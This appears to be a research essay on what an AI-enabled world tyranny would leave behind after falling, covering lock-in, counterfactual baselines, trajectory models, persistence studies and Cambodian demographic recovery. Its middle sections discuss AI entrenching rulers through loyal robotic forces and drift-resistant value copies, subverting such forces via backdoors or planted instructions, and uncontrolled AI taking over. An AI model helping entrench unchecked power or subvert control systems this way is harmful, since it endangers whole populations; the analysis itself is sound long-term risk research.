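# What an AI-enabled tyranny leaves behind after it falls

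## Temporary tyranny and the claim that its end restores the earlier course

An AI-enabled tyranny is rule by one person or a small group, without effective checks, that depends on artificial intelligence (AI) for coercion, administration or persuasion. No government today clearly fits that description, though several use AI in some of these ways. Writers on long-term risk have worried mainly about tyrannies that never end. A tyranny that lasts sixty years, or three hundred, and then falls gets less attention, probably because its fall looks like good news. It usually would be, but whether humanity then returns to its earlier course depends on what the regime did while it held power.

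The economist Bryan Caplan clearly stated the optimistic view, without quite endorsing it. Writing for Econlib (2005) about a chapter he was preparing on totalitarianism (rule that demands that the population submit completely to the state), he noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Soviet killing fell greatly after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to fairly normal lives. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asked whether these regimes were short-lived inherently or by accident. If inherently, he wrote, totalitarianism "probably does not count as a 'global catastrophic risk' at all". If by accident, so that future rulers could learn to prolong their rule indefinitely, it becomes one of the most important such risks to stop before it starts.

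### The missing premise

A short-lived regime is a small risk only if all or most of the damage ends when it falls. Caplan doesn't argue for that assumption in his post. Most of the other contributors to the volume were natural scientists writing about hazards such as asteroids and nuclear war, and people don't judge the risk from an asteroid by how long the impact lasts.

The inference also fits poorly with the subject of the book it was meant for. The finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), appeared in a collection about risks that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A short-lived regime can cause damage on that scale. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which problems to spend their careers on, opens its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism* with the Khmer Rouge, which ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its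 people. A world government that killed at the same rate for four years would kill about two billion people.

So the more careful claim is that, however terrible the deaths, humanity afterwards returns to roughly its earlier course. Caplan seems to have had something like this in mind. When he returned to the subject for Econlib (2008), he asked whether a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, which excludes one that lasts sixty years.

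But the opening of *The totalitarian threat* gives a reason to doubt even the careful version. Caplan writes that over 100 million civilians died at the hands of these governments in the twentieth century, and that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to retain power. Its main function was to change human behaviour, turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. A ruler who kills to remake people, rather than only to stay in office, is trying to produce a change that will outlast his rule. He may fail, but knowing when his rule ended isn't enough to tell whether he did.

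### What "unrecoverable" excludes

An existential catastrophe is the destruction, or permanent and drastic reduction, of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by the kind of future humanity gets stuck in: extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation survives but in a terrible form, "with little or no value". An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile classed an extremely long-lived global totalitarian regime as an unrecoverable dystopia.

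Life under a tyranny that eventually falls may be as bad, year for year, as life under one that never ends, but only the endless one is an unrecoverable dystopia. A regime that falls can still cause an existential catastrophe, because Ord's types of existential catastrophe describe which futures remain open, and a government can close off futures before it collapses. It might start a war that ends civilisation. Or everyone might go free in a world that has permanently lost most of what it could have become, which would meet the general definition of existential catastrophe even if "dystopia" is an odd name for it.

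Lock-in is the more useful idea for regimes that end. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines it as a large drop in uncertainty about how an important feature of the long-run future will turn out. The uncertainty is notable beforehand, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability. These probabilities are roughly those of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat the weather, or the DNA of future people, as random. Two of the paper's examples don't require a surviving government: extinction, and many independent groups sending colonisation waves in different directions, which makes global coordination permanently infeasible.

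Ord describes lock-in differently, as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires saying who can change what, which is hard to do for beings that someone created not to want certain changes. That difficulty is close to the practical problem. Suppose a tyrant raises a population that does not want the old institutions back, and then dies. The survivors are free to restore them but won't, and a well-informed observer could have predicted this. That outcome plainly counts as lock-in on the predictive wording, though it is debatable whether it does on Ord's.

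Lock-in can also be good, as with a permanent ban on the worst weapons, and it can happen gradually. Rulers could first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to secure centuries more, so a regime that falls in its sixtieth year may already have partly achieved lock-in. Some lasting effects are too small to count as catastrophes. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* includes them under its title phrase, which refers to effects that could easily not have happened, last for much of civilisation's future and predictably change that future's value.

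### Why such a regime might outlast earlier ones

Every dictator so far has needed other people because, as Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* points out, military force requires personnel and government action relies on civil servants. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a military and police force made up instead of drones and robots designed to follow orders with total loyalty. The same change could reach the rest of the economy. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon employs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, and someone had to convince those people that the work was at least acceptable. AI workforces would remove that need, along with much of a government's selfish reason for keeping its population healthy and content, since such people work better, pay more tax and rebel less.

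Many past revolts succeeded because the army joined in or stood aside. Reliable automated forces would do neither, and Finnveden and colleagues think a revolt against forces that stay loyal would be implausible if the gap in power were large enough.

Caplan thought the main weakness of totalitarian states was succession, because a regime outlives its founder only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer societies exist, a totalitarian state must either expose its potential successors to them, which demoralises the successors, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded on Econlib that the technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the political danger is movement towards world government.

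AI could plausibly do the technological part. A dictator could direct a system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, and the system would not age. Finnveden and colleagues describe how its builders might prevent drift. They could store the original values in many places with digital error correction, start up a fresh copy for each hard decision, and take majority votes among copies with slightly different histories. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain that drift can be prevented than that information can survive, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

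It is unclear how many years all this adds. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited as forthcoming, indicates that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose office in some other way first. Caplan's evidence concerns ideology in the Soviet Union and communist China, where he thinks succession was by far the biggest source of change. Both findings could be right, since ending old age might do little for an ordinary strongman, whose rivals remove him anyway, but a great deal for a regime that has already dealt with its rivals.

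A regime that rules the whole world also has no foreign enemies to defeat it. Foreign armies ended Nazi Germany after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. A world government would also escape the subtler pressure of comparison with other countries. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see people elsewhere who were richer and happier.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent totalitarianism below 1%, based on what its profile calls a highly simplified calculation. For that outcome, a totalitarian regime has to emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. A temporary world tyranny needs only the first two steps. If a regime that has reached dominance is more likely than not to fall eventually, a temporary world tyranny is more probable than a permanent one, and much more probable if permanence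 is very unlikely. The below-1% figure is therefore not an upper bound on the chance of a temporary one.

### Why it might still fall

Replacing soldiers with machines rules out coups by soldiers but makes another kind easier, because anyone who subverts the control system gains control of the army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyber-warfare as ways to do this. A plotter may not need the whole force, since Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If several people share power, each has reason to fear that a colleague will try this, and perhaps reason to try it first.

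The AI systems are also a danger to the ruler. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that dictatorships are far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies, because dictators have usually removed the institutions that could resist it. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

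The legal scholar Scott Veitch takes this furthest, claiming in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. No security agency can stop the technology from crossing borders. States that govern by threat cannot jail or frighten an autonomous agent, and it cannot feel loyalty to the nation or the party. The economic gains that such states want from AI would also leave more of their citizens redundant and disaffected.

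The point about punishment is weaker than it looks. A ruler doesn't need to frighten an AI system that already does what he wants. He needs a way to build such a system and check that it stays that way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several, including testing the system in large numbers of simulated situations and using tools to read its reasoning directly. They concede that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Veitch's argument mostly fails if the regime solves that problem, but holds up fairly well if it stays unsolved. That would be little comfort to the regime's subjects, because an AI that its rulers can't control may take over the world. Disaffected citizens are also much less of a threat to a state that doesn't need them as workers or soldiers.

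Surveillance provides a more empirical reason for doubt. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes an "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold leads the police to round up innocent people, who then have a grievance, while a high one misses real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, even a system that is right 99% of the time flags mostly innocent people. If ten people in a million are threats, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in a thousand is a real threat. Faster computers would not change this ratio, although a more accurate system would improve it.

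Fear also leaves an AI model with less useful data to learn from, because people who expect punishment stop revealing what they think. *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) reproduces an abstract reporting an experiment with Chinese censorship data, in which AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression beforehand.

Iran is the hardest recent test. The government installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, yet Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in January 2026 millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. The protests are good evidence that surveillance alone does not keep a country under control, though the regime's survival is evidence that enough violence can. The men who did the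 shooting were the kind of human supporters that an automated force would replace.

The calibration dilemma has a similar limit. False alarms hurt a ruler because the people he wrongly punishes turn against him, and he needs them. A ruler who needs nobody can accept ten thousand wrongful arrests to catch ten plotters. Under such a ruler, the dilemma would mostly add victims and do less to shorten the regime.

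### What exists in late 2026

Governments have taken surveillance further than any other instrument. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six AI systems from conception to use, including licence-plate readers in the United States, live facial-recognition vans in the United Kingdom and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The researchers found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, although they had expected the features to differ significantly between kinds of regime. These features include administrative data that officials pool and use for law enforcement or political punishment, and human oversight that users don't bother to carry out. The study relied on public information about systems that are often covert, so it has gaps.

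These tools can do less than their reputation suggests. Anastasopoulos and Lian judge that AI can identify a known person in a controlled setting, filter content with predictable cues and sort leads for human officers. It is far less reliable at picking unknown dissidents out of millions of ordinary people.

Persuasive language models also exist, as do autonomous agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of actions without a person approving each one. Sania and colleagues count AI-driven disinformation campaigns among the current means of controlling information, and Veitch cites work on agents that manage money and computing resources by themselves. No one knows whether either technology could keep a population obedient for a generation.

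Designed populations, meaning people or digital minds created on a ruler's orders to hold particular values, are still hypothetical. So is a state run entirely by AI, which the arguments that a tyranny could last a very long time mostly rely on. Interstellar probes are also hypothetical, and no spacecraft has reached even 1% of the speed of light.

This worked example uses an invented regime and assumed numbers. The regime rules the whole world for 60 years and kills 10% of 8 billion people, or 800 million. From its tenth year, it sends out settlement probes at 0.8 of light speed. When it falls, its earliest probes are 40 light years away.

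## Choosing a comparison and measuring what remains

Anyone who judges the world after a tyranny has to compare it with something. They could use the world just before the regime took power, or the comparison course, which is how the world would probably have developed if the regime had never taken power.

### The world before and the world without

The world before the regime is easier to use as a comparison because it left records. But that comparison attributes to the regime all the changes, good and bad, that would have happened without it. Russians were much richer in 1991 than in 1917, but so were Finns, who left the Russian Empire in 1917 and ended up richer than Russians. Russia's growth is therefore weak evidence that communism helped.

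The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose the regime lasts 60 years, as in the worked case. Suppose also that the value of a year of human life on Earth, however one counts it, stands at 100 on the day of the takeover and would have grown by 1% a year without the regime, reaching about 182 after 60 years. If it stands at 120 when the regime falls, the world is 20% better off than before the takeover but 34% worse off than it would have been. Suppose instead that without the regime a nuclear war would have left the world at 50, while the regime leaves it at 80. The world is then 20% worse off than before the takeover but 60% better off than it would have been.

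A legacy is something the regime caused, so the comparison course is the right standard, but nobody ever observes it. Many futures were possible on the day of the takeover, including some with a different tyranny, and the comparison course has to cover all of them in proportion to their probability. People will dispute those probabilities. The regime's heirs will insist that a war was coming, and its victims may remember the old world as better than it was.

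### Possible gains, and a bad earlier course

The heirs might have a point, because a government that rules the whole world has no rival great power to fight. If the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending war would otherwise have been 0.1% (another assumption), the risk over 60 years would have been about 5.8%, and a regime that removed it would have greatly benefited humanity.

Whether the regime's peace has a lasting benefit depends on the kind of danger it held off. If each year carries a separate risk, 60 peaceful years remove 60 years' worth of risk. But the danger might come from a stage that humanity has to pass through at some point, such as learning to live with a new weapon. In that case the regime has only postponed the danger, and its successors will face it once they have split into rival states.

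Even a lasting gain can be smaller than the loss that comes with it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that cuts the century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times by locking in authoritarian control. If survival without that government is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the expected value of the future is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. A lasting loss of 1% would be enough to cancel the gain.

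Another objection is that the earlier course may itself have been bad, in which case returning to it is no achievement. That seems right, but whether the regime made humanity's prospects worse than they would have been is a separate question from whether those prospects are good. A successor government mostly cares about the second question, and has no duty to rebuild a world that was heading for disaster. A bad earlier course can still serve as a baseline for the first question, because a regime can make bad prospects worse.

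### Adding up a yearly gap

One way to measure a legacy is to estimate the value missing in each year after the fall. One year of normal value is what the comparison course would have delivered in a year, and for simplicity we assume this amount stays constant. If the gap in a given year is 40%, people get 60% of normal value that year.

Suppose the gap is 40% at the fall and halves every 30 years, as it might if each new generation grew up with half the damage of its parents. The total loss over all later years is then 0.4 × 30 ÷ ln 2, or about 17 years of normal value, and it never exceeds that however long humanity lasts. A permanent gap of 1% starts much smaller, but its total loss keeps growing and passes 17 years of normal value after about 1,700 years.

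| Years since the fall | Total cost of a 40% gap that halves every 30 years | Total cost of a permanent 1% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.7 years of normal value | 0.3 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 17.3 | 10 |
| 1,730 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.3 | 10,000 |

The fading gap is also the larger of the two in each of roughly the first 160 years. A historian writing a century after the fall would therefore have good reason to treat it as the main damage, but would be wrong if humanity had more than about 1,730 years left.

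### The chance of a good long-run future

Some damage doesn't show up in the years soon after the fall. A regime might leave behind weapons that nobody has used yet, or a generation of leaders who will make a bad decision two centuries later. Such damage is better measured as a change in the probability that humanity eventually reaches a good future.

Suppose the chance of a good future was 60% on the comparison course and is 55% after the regime. If every other future is worth about nothing compared with the good one, expected value has fallen by one twelfth, or about 8%. The loss depends on how much the other futures are worth. If they were worth a fifth as much as the good one, the loss would be only about 6%. If they contained enough suffering to count as minus half the value of the good one, it would be nearly 19%.

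This measure assumes that futures come in two kinds. Forethought calls that assumption Dichotomy and rejects it, partly because a permanent dictator could produce almost any level of value, depending on what he wanted. It suggests splitting an action's effect into the part that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe and the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The same split works for a regime's legacy. If the regime cuts the chance of a good future from 60% to 55% and makes that future 1% less valuable, expected value falls from 0.60 to 0.55 × 0.99, or 0.5445, a loss of about 9%.

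The obvious weakness is that nobody can observe the difference between 60% and 55%, whereas a yearly gap leaves evidence that a statistician could look for.

### Ord's trajectory model

Both measures fit into a mathematical framework from Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. That area equals the curve's average height multiplied by how long humanity lasts. The effect of any change is the area between the new curve and the default one, which here is the comparison course.

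The default curve's shape is unknown, but Ord shows that this hardly matters for some simple changes. He mostly discusses improvements, each of which has an opposite that a tyranny might cause. A delay shifts the rest of history to the right. A slow-down stretches it, so that everything takes, say, 1% longer. A loss lowers the curve by a fixed amount at all later times, and a diminution lowers it by a fixed percentage. The effect of a delay or slow-down depends on whether humanity's end has a fixed date, as with a dying sun, or moves along with everything else, as with an extinction caused by our own inventions.

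| Change | Effect if the end date is fixed | Effect if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of *d* years | costs *d* × (final yearly value − present yearly value) | gains *d* × present yearly value |
| Slow-down of 1% | costs about 1% of duration × (final − average yearly value) | gains about 1% of the future's total value |
| Loss of fixed size | costs its size × duration | same |
| Diminution of 1% | costs 1% of the future's total value | same |

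In Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, a delay adds value if humanity's end moves back too, because he assumes the extra years are lived at the present level. Under a tyranny, those years would be much worse. If life under the regime is worse than nothing on balance, the delay reduces total value even when the end moves back. Ord concludes that we know too little about whether faster progress would also bring the end closer to make a general case for advancing it. By the same reasoning, the complaint that a tyranny "set us back sixty years" is less informative than it sounds, because it leaves out whether the end moved too.

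It matters more how each harm grows with the length of the future. The harm from a loss or a diminution grows with that length, while the harm from a delay doesn't, except that humanity may reach greater heights if it has longer. If humanity would last a million years and spend most of them on a plateau far above the present, the worked case's 60 years, treated as a pure delay, would take away roughly 60 years of plateau. A fall from 60% to 55% in the chance of reaching the plateau would be as bad as a diminution of one twelfth, or about 83,000 years of plateau.

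Ord also models damage that fades, by multiplying the change by a decay curve that starts at 1 and falls either to zero or to some smaller positive level. Real legacies probably often settle above zero, with most of the damage healing and a little remaining. On the assumed numbers above, a gap that began at 40% and settled at 1% would look nearly healed after two centuries, even though almost all of the total loss would still be to come.

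He warns that supposedly permanent improvements, such as scientific discoveries, would often have happened later anyway. The same warning applies to damage. If the successors rediscover lost knowledge after 200 years, the regime caused only a temporary loss, but destroying something irreplaceable causes a permanent one.

The framework assumes that value is roughly quantitative and adds up over time, which some views in population ethics deny. It also leaves out parts of morality that aren't about value, such as rules nobody may break. So a tyranny could raise the area under the curve and still be impermissible.

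### Potential, expected value and the word "unrecoverable"

Existential catastrophe is usually defined by lost potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining potential as the value of the best future that is still possible. In her example, a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. The takeover was plainly a disaster, yet potential defined this way has hardly changed, because the best future is still possible. The definition would work even less well after a regime had fallen, because a free world with a 5% chance of a good future would have the same potential as one with a 60% chance.

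Another reading, how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible, excludes most of what people fear about permanent tyranny, which is humanity acting unwisely. Greaves thinks the best reading is expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by probability. An existential catastrophe is then an event that removes a large fraction of that expected value. She suggests that 90% would be a sensible threshold and that 50% would also be reasonable. A loss of one twelfth is far below either threshold, though in a million-year future it would still be a thousand times worse than a 60-year delay.

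Greaves also considers defining existential catastrophe by the value actually lost in the end. On that definition, she writes, if a dictatorship has some chance of being short-lived, the takeover has the same chance of not being an existential catastrophe. This relies on the same untested assumption as Caplan's argument, that most of the damage ends with the regime.

The choice between "before" and "without" also comes up in Greaves's paper, applied to prospects instead of living conditions. One of her definitions depends on whether objective chances got worse between two dates. Over 60 years, that would attribute to the regime anything else that went wrong in the meantime. Her preferred definition depends on how an event's occurrence would change the prospects, given what the evaluator knows. But someone writing after the fall already knows that the takeover happened, so supposing that it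 did doesn't change the prospects. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the takeover.

Another of Greaves's cases bears on temporary regimes. In the twenty-first century, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, all with lives of torture, and then dies. After 2200 everything returns to normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as in extinction. Greaves considers adding a condition of permanence to exclude such cases. A tyranny could likewise do enormous total harm without leaving a legacy.

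One can also argue for dropping the category "unrecoverable". Ord expected even the worst dystopias to end, and to leave humanity more likely than before to fall into extinction or collapse. On this argument, such a dystopia is bad for the long run mainly because it keeps humanity on Earth until something kills it, so it belongs with premature extinction. "Recoverable" disasters raise the same danger by a smaller amount, and analysts have to estimate the probabilities with or without the category. "Recovery" is also vague, since writers have used it to mean getting back industry, today's technology, or a space programme that could settle other worlds.

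Much of this is persuasive. A sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable would encourage the mistake of assuming that the harm ends when the regime falls. But the argument goes too far when it treats every lasting loss as a form of early extinction. A civilisation could survive its tyrant and spread to other stars while still practising his cruelty. The loss would then lie in how people lived, however long they lasted.

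Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep recoverability as their dividing line and define it better than most. Recovery requires enough remaining capacity for a viable human future, with people still able to influence where civilisation goes, but it need not bring back today's institutions or technologies. That works as a minimum standard for a successor government, but it's too coarse as a measure because a world could meet it and still have lost one twelfth of its expected value.

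### Do the effects wash out?

All of this assumes that a regime's effects can last. A common objection is that they can't, because over a long enough time the consequences of any event mix with so many others that they fade. Extinction is the only exception, because nobody is left to undo it. On that view, a fallen tyranny always leaves a fading gap, and the loss is always something like 17 years.

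In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill first replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation lives here. Anyone who thinks preventing it matters a great deal must already believe that one civilisation can be predictably better than another, which is the kind of judgement the objection was supposed to rule out.

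An effect fully answers the objection only if it meets all three conditions of persistent path-dependence: it could easily not have happened, it lasts for much of civilisation's future, and it predictably changes that future's value. The last condition excludes many effects. For example, sixty years of world rule would change who met whom, so within a few generations almost no one alive would be someone who would have existed on the comparison course. That difference would be contingent and permanent, but there is no reason to expect the new people to be better or worse because of it, so it doesn't count.

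MacAskill accepts that almost everything in past civilisations kept changing. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot. Values and regimes changed in the past because people died, couldn't determine what their children would believe, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals also caused change. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes. He expects most of this century's reduction in uncertainty about the value of the future to come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

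His reply concerns lock-in generally, and only part of it applies to a regime that has ended. An AI system built to enforce a constitution forever has failed if the government it protected is gone, unless the system outlived its makers. An immortal dictator who loses power loses his monopoly of force and most of his influence, though a successor might take over the monopoly intact.

Other mechanisms can persist without the regime. A designed population would still hold its values after the fall, and MacAskill notes that it would need no surveillance because it would never rebel. People who had altered their own minds to make a belief unshakeable would keep that belief. Groups that had taken distant star systems might keep those too, if defence dominance holds there. If nearly every possible technology had been invented by the time of the fall, there would be little further technological change,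 which used to be one of the main forces breaking up old arrangements, so whatever the regime left behind would be harder to dislodge.

So the reply works for a fallen regime only if something other than the regime's power maintains the effect. History has examples of effects that lasted and effects that didn't. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, ran from 1209 to 1229 and killed about 200,000 of them. Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350, and no further crusade was needed to prevent its return. Mary I of England burned Protestants and made everyone attend Mass, but her successor outlawed the Mass within a few years of her death. The Cathar case shows that a temporary persecution can have effects lasting centuries, though that is still a tiny fraction of a million years.

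A subtler version of the objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best course over time. If so, a free successor would gradually correct whatever the tyrant had taught. Forethought replies that future people might never work out what is right, or might work it out and not care. Both seem more likely than usual after a tyranny, since the regime would have had decades to discourage people from asking what is right.

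### How researchers detect a legacy

Whether effects fade over centuries is partly an empirical question, and economists have studied it extensively. In *An introduction to the Handbook of Historical economics*, Federico describes the ideal as a merger of history and economics, combining historians' knowledge of the sources with economists' models and statistics. A typical persistence study takes a map of something that happened long ago and tests whether the same places differ today, after allowing for other influences such as climate. Well-known papers have linked the slave trade to slower development in modern Africa, and colonial boundaries to present-day poverty in Peru.

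These studies often report t statistics of four or five. A t statistic is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error. Researchers usually treat anything above about two as unlikely to be chance, so four or five looks like overwhelming evidence.

The economist Morgan Kelly challenged this in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other anyway. If one town is poor, the next probably is too, so a hundred towns may provide only as much independent information as a handful. Many variables also follow broad geographic trends. Northern Italy differs from southern Italy in many ways, so almost any historical variable that changes from north to south will appear to explain almost any modern one.

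Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, show how serious this problem can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a random "historical" value and a random "modern" value. They generated the two sets of values separately, but made neighbouring towns realistically similar. In one run, the t statistic for the relationship between the two was −3.8. Standard methods that don't correct for location would put the chance of such a result at one in ten thousand, but a tenth of all runs were at least that extreme, and 38% produced a t statistic above two.

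They then retested a leading result from each of 30 published studies. With methods designed for such data, only two effects were significant at the usual 5% level, and two more at 10%. In two thirds of the studies, the effect reversed in at least one part of the map. The slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020) show that the estimates also shrank after controls for region and similar checks. In at least six studies, they fell to a quarter of their original size or less.

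Defenders of the field have accepted some of this criticism. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, questions whether the critiques are valid and concludes that persistence is real. But he grants that researchers commonly credit the wrong cause or try many specifications until one comes out significant. He wants future work to focus on mechanisms and on when persistence breaks down, which is what anyone assessing what a fallen tyranny left behind most needs to know. Becker, Boll and Voth (2026), in *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis*, released software that tests for and corrects an extreme form of the problem, so at least one prominent defender now treats it as serious.

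The criticism means that history provides weaker evidence for centuries-long legacies than the published t statistics suggested, but it doesn't show that those legacies wash out. An insignificant result can mean that the effect is absent or that the data are too poor to measure it, and Conley and Kelly say they can't tell which.

A world tyranny would be harder to study than any of these cases. Researchers could survey people from both sides of divided Germany after reunification, but a regime that had ruled everywhere would leave no population that had lived outside it. They would have to compare places it had treated harshly with places it had treated mildly. Neighbouring provinces would probably have had similar treatment and similar earlier histories, so researchers would face Kelly's problem. Sharp administrative borders would help, as would good records from before the takeover, if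 the regime had not destroyed them.

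## Mass killing: what recovers and what does not

In the worked case, the regime kills an assumed 800 million people out of 8 billion. The victims lose the rest of their lives. The world's population is smaller than on the comparison course, and its composition changes if the killers targeted some groups, such as men or doctors. Whole peoples may also disappear, along with their languages and family lines. Of these four losses, only the size of the population tends to recover by itself, so its recovery is weak evidence that the others have recovered.

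Suppose that all the killing comes just before the regime falls and that each victim would have lived another 40 years. The regime has then taken 32 billion years of life, and no later event can reduce that figure, because children born afterwards don't restore the victims' lives. The loss is much smaller when measured by population size. If the population would otherwise have stayed at 8 billion, and the surviving population grows by half a percent a year, the yearly shortfalls add up to about 8.6 billion years of life before the gap closes. If value is proportional to the number of people alive, that is about one year of normal value.

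### Closing the gap in numbers

If the population grows half a percentage point a year faster than on the comparison course, its ratio to the comparison population rises by about 0.5% a year. A ratio of 0.9 returns to 1 after about 21 years, and a ratio of 0.75 after about 58 years. These times depend heavily on the extra growth, which is an assumption in every row below.

| Extra growth per year | 10% deficit | 25% deficit | One-third deficit |
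|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 105 years | 288 years | 406 years |
| 0.25 | 42 | 115 | 162 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 58 | 81 |
| 1 | 11 | 29 | 41 |

The deficit at the fall may also differ from the death toll. Frightened, hungry or separated people have fewer children. The world now has roughly 130 million births a year, and if a third of them were lost for a decade, about 430 million more people would be missing. That would raise the worked case's deficit to about 15%, which would take about 33 years to close. Deaths in the regime's final war would add to it. But if the regime did most of its killing in its first decade, most of the adult victims would have died by the time it fell even if the regime had spared them. The remaining gap would mainly be the children and grandchildren they never had.

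Cambodia is the closest we have to a test. *The boundaries of genocide* ran repeated simulations of the country's population to account for poor records. Its median estimate is 1.9 million excess deaths under the Khmer Rouge, or 21% of the population at risk, and 95% of the simulations fell between 1.2 and 2.8 million. Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010) estimates 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths. It attributes 800,000 to 1.3 million of them to violence and the rest to starvation, overwork and other causes.

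Cambodia's fertility recovered quickly after the Khmer Rouge fell. Heuveline and Poch found in *The impact of violence on fertility* that fertility fell by a third under the regime. Marriages then surged for two years, and for a decade after that, married couples had children at a higher rate than before the Khmer Rouge. According to IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys, 52.9% of Cambodians were under 19 at the 1998 census, which means more than half the population had been born since the regime fell.

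That recovery started from a high birth rate. Many Cambodians had put off marrying, and once they married they had large families. A population with a low birth rate has far fewer postponed births to make up. A couple who wanted one child and waited for the regime to fall will probably still have only one.

The extra growth needed is also larger than it looks, because half a percentage point a year compounds to about 16% over a 30-year generation. If women in the comparison population would have had 1.5 children on average, the survivors would need to have about 1.74. They would have to keep having larger families than they otherwise would for about two decades, although their population wouldn't have to grow, because the comparison population would be shrinking too. Even Cambodia would now start from a lower fertility rate. *Determinants of modern contraceptive use among married and sexually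 active unmarried women* reports that the country's fertility fell from 3.8 births per woman in 2000 to 2.7 in 2014, and was still 2.7 in 2021–22.

Some evidence suggests that bereaved people do have more children. In Matlab, a district of Bangladesh, *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* found that women who lost a working-age relative after marrying had 0.21 more children, although they tended to have their first child later. Adding 0.21 to 1.5 children per woman would be a 14% increase, which is nearly enough. But the confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.40, and these women had lost relatives in a society that was otherwise still working. *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats* reports that births usually fall during wars and rise afterwards, but that the evidence on disasters is too thin for general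 conclusions. For a world with low birth rates, 21 years is optimistic, and the gap might never close.

### Who is missing

Selective killing can drastically change the proportions between groups in a population. Suppose the educated class is 15% of the population and the regime kills 10% of the population, all from that class. Two thirds of the educated die, and their share of the population falls from 15% to under 6%. If the regime had killed 10% of every group instead, the proportions would not have changed.

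The Khmer Rouge also killed selectively, though less so. *The Long-Term Legacy of the Khmer Rouge Period in Cambodia* (De Walque 2004) uses a national survey from 2000 in which 15,557 women reported the births and deaths of their 78,852 brothers and sisters. Hunger and disease usually kill small children first, but in Cambodia people who were 15 to 34 in 1975 had a 12–14% chance of dying between 1975 and 1979, compared with about 6% for children aged 5 to 14. Young men died most often, which suggests that violence was a major cause. Death rates were also higher among people from urban families and among men whose sisters had been to secondary school, whereas in most poor countries urban and educated people live longer.

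These figures are too low because the survey misses many families that left no survivors to interview. De Walque checked his method against a reconstruction of the whole population and found that his method captured only 28% to 65% of the deaths, depending on age and sex.

Some of the changes in the makeup of the population were less lasting than one might expect. Young men were scarce in the early 1980s, yet by 2000 at least 95% of women born between 1950 and 1964 had married. The gaps in age and schooling between partners narrowed. The damage to schooling was clearer. The regime had closed the secondary schools, and people who were teenagers then, especially men, ended up with less education than those just older or just younger. The damage disappears as that age group dies, unless its members pass the disadvantage on to their children.

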